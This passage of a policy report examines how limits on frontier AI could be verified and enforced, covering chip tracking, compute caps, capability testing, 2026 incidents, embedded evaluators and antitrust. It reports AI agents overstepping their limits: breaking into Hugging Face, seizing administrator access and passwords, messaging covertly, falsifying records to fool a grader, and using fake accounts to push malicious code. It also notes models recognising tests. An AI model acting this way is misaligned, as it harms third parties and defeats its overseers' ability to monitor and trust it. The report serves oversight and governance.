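A newer method checks where a chip is by timing its replies. A trusted server sends a message that only that chip can answer correctly, using a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer. Making it seem closer is harder, but the owner can do it by using a faster connection than the inspectors assumed or by controlling the server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods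 for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers up to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Neither can locate a chip that is switched off.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips. An industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's staff telling him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that one option in the bill, "periodic" audits, would give smugglers time to prepare.

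In early December, lawmakers were still negotiating over whether to include the Act in the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported.

Physical inspection is the most established method, but a determined owner can fool inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme replaced the missing equipment with non-working copies of servers that had real-looking labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch the machines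 on to check that they work.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in particular chips, chosen at random, within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner has secretly moved 10% of its chips, a request for 22 chips has about a 90% chance of including at least one that is missing. If the owner has moved only 1%, the inspector needs to request about 230 for the same chance. This works only for chips on a register, so it would not reveal a hidden stock of unregistered chips.

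### Recording what the chips do

At a declared site, inspectors need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange much more data during training, so slow cables between them could prevent training while still allowing existing models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic.

A stronger check would require the developer to save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. An inspector would pick one interval at random, repeat that part of the training and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. This would expose false records, but it would not detect work that the developer had left out of them.

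*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem by proposing a way to record all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. Inspectors could use the record as evidence of what the chips had done, but someone would still have to interpret it.

| Method | What it can show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping records | Who bought the chips | In use, but open to forgery |
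| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | In use, but costly |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Usable now |
| Timed replies | Roughly where a running chip is | Prototype |
| Random return requests | Whether owners still have their chips | Proposed |
| Repeating logged training | Whether a training log is accurate | Research |
| Recording a cluster's traffic | What data went in and out | Research |
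| Tamper-resistant controls on chips | What kind of work a chip did | Research |

Scher and colleagues expected it to take another two to five years to develop controls that could resist a competent state. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the sites, and owners would have to switch off any chips that the inspectors could not check.

### How long a hidden site needs

An H100 delivers about 40% of its maximum speed during training, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A thousand of them deliver 4 × 10^17, so they take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand take about 29 days.

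| Hidden chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Inspectors have to find the site before the training run ends. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, they would catch the 1,000-chip site before it reached 10^25 FLOP about 63% of the time, but the 10,000-chip site only about 10% of the time. The smaller site is harder to see, so the monthly chance of finding it would probably be lower, which would narrow this gap. An operator could also divide 10,000 chips among ten buildings and link them over the internet. Training would be less efficient, but each building would be too small to stand out in satellite images.

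A higher cap is much easier to enforce. To break a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year, a violator would need 100,000 hidden chips, and a site that size uses as much electricity as a small city. A site with 10,000 chips could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in three days. The draft agreement gives a country five days to answer another's request for clarification, so the training run could be over before the answer arrived.

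But the table shows only the time needed to reach the cap, which may be far below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. If superintelligence took 10^26 FLOP, the 10,000-chip site would need another 286 days to build it after breaking the institute's cap. Under a cap of 10^27, a company could build the same system openly and legally. The case for a strict cap is that it gives inspectors more time between the first violation and a catastrophe.

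### What wears a cap down

That margin shrinks as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed halves every eight months, then after two years a fixed cap allows models that would originally have needed eight times as much compute. The 1,000-chip site that needed 290 days would then need 36 days to build an equally capable model.

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold each year, which means it halves every seven and a half months and falls ninefold in two years. Their figure comes from a 2024 study, before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies, so the current rate may be higher. If the compute needed halved every four months, it would fall 64-fold in two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed sevenfold on its own, according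 to the study.

The draft therefore restricts research as well as compute. Without the research restriction, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap and looking for ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other checks do, because there will still be few factories and inspectors can check declared chips however low the cap is.

Developers can also stay under a cap by distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less compute. A regulator could count the large model's compute towards the small one's total, but would then have to prove where the training data came from. Anyone can distil an open model that is already on the internet, so even a perfect cap on new models would not prevent this.

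Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by rewarding them for solving problems. The institute's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to such training of existing models, but it is unclear whether several smaller runs count together. A company could request eleven runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, which would add up to almost 10^24. Inspectors would have to approve each run, so they could stop this if they noticed the pattern.

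A cap on training does not limit the computation used to run a model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a company with 10^25 FLOP could have its 10^11-parameter model produce 5 × 10^13 tokens. That is more than three times the text the model was trained on, and the company could use them for long chains of reasoning or for thousands of agents working together. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought existing models were probably not capable enough for such use to bring superintelligence much closer. Models now do a growing share of AI research, so a treaty signed today would need to control how people run models as well as train them.

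### A ban on new data centres

A government could also limit compute by stopping the construction of data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or racks built for at least 20 kilowatts.

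Inspectors could enforce the moratorium fairly easily, since a large building site is visible from the air and needs permits. But it would not stop training runs in existing data centres. A 20-megawatt site with 20,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, and many existing sites are much larger. If "upgrading" includes replacing old chips with faster ones, the bill would slow the growth of compute, but better algorithms would continue to let companies do more with the compute they had.

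The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed laws meeting a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. One condition bears on the danger from AGI: federal officials would have to approve AI products as safe before release. Others concern electricity bills, the climate, local consent, union jobs and sharing AI companies' wealth. The range of conditions helps attract people who dislike data centres for different reasons. It also means that the moratorium could continue after the safety problem was solved if Congress still disagreed about wages, or could end with laws that did not mention superintelligence.

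The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, presents this as a way to promote global coordination on safety. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would at first cut off allies as well as rivals. Some might build their own supply, which would make chips harder to track.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December, but the idea was gaining support. In November, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Food & Water Watch's campaign page *Congress* lists Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as a supporter. He would normally become the committee's chair in January.

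### Surveillance and power

Opponents of a compute cap worry that governments could use its enforcement powers against their own people. The institute's draft would let officials inspect training data, follow researchers from job to job and possibly switch off other people's chips remotely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists a more intrusive option, automatically checking every prompt and answer for signs of forbidden research. People discuss their health, politics and marriages with chatbots, so a government could easily use that access for other purposes. The institute's draft would also concentrate power in Washington and Beijing, which would share all the information collected and could each veto any decision.

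Supporters reply that the limit of 16 H100s affects almost no private individuals, and that governments already place resident inspectors in nuclear power plants. This is a good answer for large data centres, which belong to companies and can be inspected without intruding on anyone's private life, but a weaker one for researchers. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain knowledge about nuclear weapons secret even if a private citizen worked it out. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, and research on algorithms is much closer to ordinary mathematics and programming than bomb design is.

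Scher and colleagues argue that going without this surveillance would be worse, because an obedient superintelligence would give whoever controlled it, perhaps between one and ten people, power that nobody could check. The argument deserves serious attention from anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts that it is coming would see the surveillance as a certain harm, accepted to prevent a tyranny they don't expect.

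To reduce the intrusion on privacy, inspectors could check summaries or encrypted records instead of reading the data, and a law could forbid them to pass anything else to the police. The level of the cap matters more. At 10^27 FLOP, a regulator could concentrate on a fairly small number of enormous sites, while at 10^24 it would need to know about equipment that fits in a cupboard. If algorithms kept improving, even the looser cap would eventually have to come down, and home computers could become powerful enough to be a concern. The institute's researchers consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and would instead restrict what scientists can research.

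## Testing whether a system has crossed a line

An inspector can work out a training run's compute without knowing anything about the finished model, but enforcing a limit on capability or behaviour requires testing the model itself. Testers choose tasks that stand in for the danger, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and try to get the model to perform as well as it can. They compare its score with a threshold, and then somebody has to decide whether the model has crossed the line.

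### From a score to a verdict

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is at this level if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already suspected that Astra might qualify and ran more evaluations before deciding.

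The words "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement, and OpenAI was judging its own product. Its verdict meant only that Astra needed stronger safeguards, whereas the Beijing scientists' red line on cyberattacks would probably have forbidden the model altogether.

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers therefore give the model tools, time and repeated attempts, and often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. A model that succeeds on one attempt in twenty has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts, and the second figure matters more if a criminal can easily retry. A threshold therefore has to state how many attempts count. One success proves that the model can do the task, but even a long run of failures doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right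 way to use it.

Tests also become less useful once models score close to the maximum, because they can't show how far the newest one exceeds what they can measure. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that this had happened by August 2026 to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research. Anthropic still rated the risk as low. It had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report in February, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

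METR's evaluators read a private version of that report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is secondary in a risk assessment, since both sides reach the same overall conclusion, but under a red line it would determine whether the developer had broken the rule, however small the danger looked.

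### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers give a model 1,000 chances to break a rule and it never does. If it breaks the rule with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)^1000

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. For any large number n of clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/n.

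That guarantee is weak for a popular product, since it still allows up to three million failures in a billion uses. That many might be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but even one might be too many under a rule against unapproved copying. To lower the limit to 1,000 failures with the same confidence, testers would need about three million clean trials. This is feasible for short answers that software can mark, but hardly for jobs that take an agent all day.

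The bound also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of uses are long jobs of a kind that the testers never tried, and the model breaks the rule in a tenth of them. It would break the rule a million times in a billion uses, but the tests would show no violations no matter how often the testers repeated them. Models also often recognise when they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

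Testing agents one at a time also assumes that they act independently, which may not be true. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the July attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI and published their results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. As the attack gathered pace, 533 agents were active on a message board they were not supposed to have, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Many of them might not have done so alone. A thousand clean trials of single agents are therefore weak evidence of what a thousand agents would do together.

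### The July attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 were an unplanned test of behaviour limits. In the largest, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and the models lacked some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained some private data, as well as passwords and keys to other systems. They also took control of an OpenAI research cluster.

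Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, about five days after it began. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company linked the attack to its agents the next day and went public on 21 July. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages or how much they mattered. Eight weeks passed between the first sign and the public admission, although nobody appears to have been hiding anything.

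It took another five weeks to learn the scale of the attack. The public had first heard that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Wijk and colleagues put the number at about 700, out of roughly 1,200 that had been communicating.

Whether the agents crossed the Beijing red lines depends on which line one takes:

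- Power seeking: they probably crossed it. They took administrator access that nobody had given them, and some stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and passwords for the group.
- Cyberattacks: they probably had the forbidden ability, since they broke into two companies without human direction.
- Deception: this is less clear. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated, but in the cases they saw, the agents wanted to fool an automated grader and not people. The red line concerns consistent deception of designers or regulators.
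- Replication: it seems to have held, since OpenAI's account mentions no agent copying its own model.

OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also extended its monitoring to more internal work. After a severe alert, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying this incident, so it may do less well on the next one.

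### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems in three incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the simulation was misconfigured. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while collecting records to show METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but did not try to hide what they had done.

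Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. The share of incidents the search detects matters more than the number of records it covers, and finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that this share is high. A search that detects only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model did things outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. If those accounts passed as people, the model crossed one of the easier red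 lines in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which would forbid AI to pose as a human.

Nine violations in 43 runs is a rate of about 21%, which is high for something this serious. Yet a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a one in ten chance of seeing no violation. Newer Claude models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports two possible explanations, better training and awareness of being tested. The difference matters to a regulator because only better training would make the models safer in use.

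| Incident | Who noticed | When the public learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Breach: after 5 days. OpenAI's role: after 10 days | Delayed training, wider monitoring, an outside investigation |
| Three Anthropic test incidents | Anthropic, by searching old records | 30 July | Anthropic notified those affected |
| Fourth Anthropic incident, January | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | By 9 September, about eight months later | Search of 481 million records |
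| Claude Mythos 5 in a UK government test, July | AISI | 4 August | Pause in the riskiest cyber tests |

UK AISI restricted internet access and began monitoring its tests as they ran. It resumed most of them around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped its agents before they reached someone else's computers. Hugging Face announced the July breach first, and the January case might have remained unknown if Anthropic had not been preparing records for an outsider. A law that relied on developers to report their own violations would therefore miss any they had not noticed.

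All these incidents happened in tests, where developers or testers had removed safeguards to see what the models could do, so they are a poor guide to how often a customer's chatbot would do the same. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. But the incidents also show that testing for a dangerous capability can itself cause harm, and that a behaviour limit has to apply inside the laboratory as well as to released products.

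Agents had been misbehaving inside companies before the summer. The Decoder reported that METR collected 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions for its first *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Some agents had tried to hide what they did. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied models and private information for the report, and approved what METR could disclose from that information.

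A safeguard can also be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August it disclosed that the filters had not covered millions of conversations between its models and contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. A test of the model with its filters on would not have revealed this gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls the gap the most serious item in the company's risk report.

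### Evaluators inside the companies

Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI showed them more than a thousand complete records of what agents had done, but could redact anything not already public. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let outsiders in for longer, as Amodei had proposed in his September essay.

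On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The METR staff also have company computers and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

OpenAI followed in November with four groups. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. These are useful questions, but no group is free to look wherever it likes.

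Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, 2026).

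OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. It wants time to fix problems first, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but harder to defend for a finding that a model has crossed a red line, because the public would be exposed to the danger in the meantime. But Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so readers will at least be able to tell what it was not allowed to examine.

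### What METR could establish

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, with different amounts of access. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that AI automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. It found that a staff survey cited as evidence was too small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model.

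The October review concerned the risk from misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. However, they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

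They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Each new model weakens that reason, so their agreement is temporary. Some examples left out of the published report also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

By November METR had much deeper access, for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had been able to publish everything it wrote when it had seen little, but this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's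 judgement because they cannot see most of its best evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but should see enough evidence to reach their own conclusions. She also argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove and scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. If she is right, even a regulator with full access to a laboratory could not certify that a system was controllable, which several of the proposed bans require before they can be lifted.

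Others doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Similar ties might require an accountant to decline an audit.

METR has twice told Anthropic in public that the company's evidence was inadequate, which is some defence against the charge that METR is too friendly. The criticism that it lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR can report that a model may have crossed a threshold, as it did in November, but cannot order anyone to act on it.

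### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem long before an evaluator arrives, as the OpenAI team did in late May. They can also report things that no test would reveal, for example that a manager ignored a bad result or that the company never showed a model to its assessors.

Employees of AI companies have strong reasons to keep quiet if a system crosses a line. They may lose their jobs or be sued for revealing secrets, and much of their wealth may be in company shares. OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it until 2024, when it dropped the practice after the public found out.

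California's law on frontier models now protects employees responsible for safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report it internally. An engineer on another team who discovered a violation might not be protected.

A public resignation provides less precise evidence that a company has crossed a red line. To establish that, an inspector would need to know which model was involved, what it did and where to find the records, but Jacob Coxon's warning in September was mostly about how the industry behaves.

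NPR reported that under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the embedded assessors, the assessors must inform the company before any substantive conversation. The assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to use a channel that alerts the company first. A confidential line to a regulator would serve that employee better.

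A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 50 employees know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If protection for whistleblowers doubled each person's chance to 4%, this would rise to 87%. If only ten people know, the chance at 2% each is 18%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues who have convinced themselves that the work is safe may all stay silent. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to notice a violation.

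## Enforcement within a country and by companies

Developers themselves enforce nearly all of today's limits on frontier models, so when a tester or an employee shows that a model has crossed a line, it is usually up to the developer to stop. Governments have stronger tools, such as licences, fines and prison sentences, but so far they have applied them mainly to selling and using AI, and hardly at all to building it.

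### The promises made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit, on 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, saying which risks it would find intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, which comes close to a red line.

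But each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and decided whether its safeguards were adequate, and governments set no penalty for breaking the promise. A company could also rewrite its framework before a model reached the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened the parts of their frameworks that would have required a halt.

| Date | Framework | What the company promised |
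|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, first version | To pause scaling whenever its safety measures fell behind |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | To continue development only if safeguards brought a model's risk below "critical" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, revised version | To halt at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, third version | To consider a delay if it led the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant |

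Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards had to work well enough to lower a model's risk score. Since April 2025, OpenAI has been able to continue developing a model once it specifies what adequate safeguards would be. The revised version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly discloses the change and judges that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. When Astra reached the critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and kept the model.

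Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally because it thought stopping would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. That argument may be right, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise.

Companies have been better at keeping promises to add safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon, so it released the model under stricter protections, as its policy required. A few days earlier, however, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude some thefts by insiders. The protections also included the filters that missed contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026, which was almost as long as the filters had existed.

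The best-known halt so far was prompted by a chief executive's alarm at a security breach, not by a threshold. A company that pauses for this reason can resume once he is no longer alarmed. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

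### What Amodei offered and asked for

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, sets out a three-step plan. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei called on governments to make the other frontier companies do the same.

The second step is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The third step is for democratic governments to try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

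Anthropic promised to accept monitoring but made slowing down conditional on what others do. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. But he also wrote, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China. On that view, the time available for safety depends on how far behind Chinese companies are, which nobody knows precisely.

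Amodei's rivals answered the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman, who had already said on a podcast in July that companies might have to pace development, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, had dissented two days before the essay appeared, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, an investor's newsletter.

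Altman also promised to match the evaluators and said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, ABC News reported. That remark appeared in a lawsuit within a week.

### Why antitrust law matters

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow its own work, but if competitors agree to slow down together, their customers lose the better products that competition would have produced. Customers would similarly lose out if oil companies agreed to pump less. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

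On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and damages of three times their losses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that their complaint relies on public statements, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. As confirmation, they cite a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

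The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety fears are fake, and may not need to. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh safety against competition, because Congress had already chosen competition. The AI companies can answer that they have agreed only on a direction and that talks about testing methods are ordinary safety work. A pact with dates or limits on training would be much harder to defend.

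Most experts think companies can work together on AI safety without a special exemption from antitrust law. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust specialists of varied politics, and the most common answer was to refuse an exemption but welcome guidance from the enforcement agencies. One contributor recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Hanley and Rao went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the request for an exemption a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

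Companies can already request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A favorable letter would reassure them about the government, but it would not stop private consumers from suing, as they did in the September case.

Antitrust law is a much greater obstacle to private pacts than to legislation. Companies that all stop at the same point because Congress ordered it have not formed a cartel, and courts have long allowed competitors to lobby together for a law. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to stop when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities: voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement with each other, through a shared auditor, or because the law requires it. The agreement and the shared auditor carry the most antitrust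 risk. Voluntary pauses avoid that risk if each company decides alone, but they leave every company free to continue development. A company that wants a binding limit therefore has good reason to ask for a statute.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. When Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, he wrote that a refusal would show "just another bid for regulatory capture". Experts who spoke to the Associated Press also suspected that the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

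One way capture could work is for large companies to support rules that only they can afford to follow. The California and New York laws are some evidence against this, since they put their main duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei has cited them as laws that spare smaller companies, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute that such exemptions free them from the burden.

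If everyone slows down at once, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Anthropic was ahead when Amodei made his proposal, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) remarked that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the share sale. Altman had put off OpenAI's sale until after 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

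By December the companies had partly met Sacks's challenge. Both had let in outside evaluators, and OpenAI had reported a pause on its most capable models. Anthropic had also begun holding itself to a speed limit on self-improvement, based on a 14-day period, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). These steps take money and time, which is evidence against the idea that the September statements were only a stunt, but none of them binds a company that changes its mind. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them.

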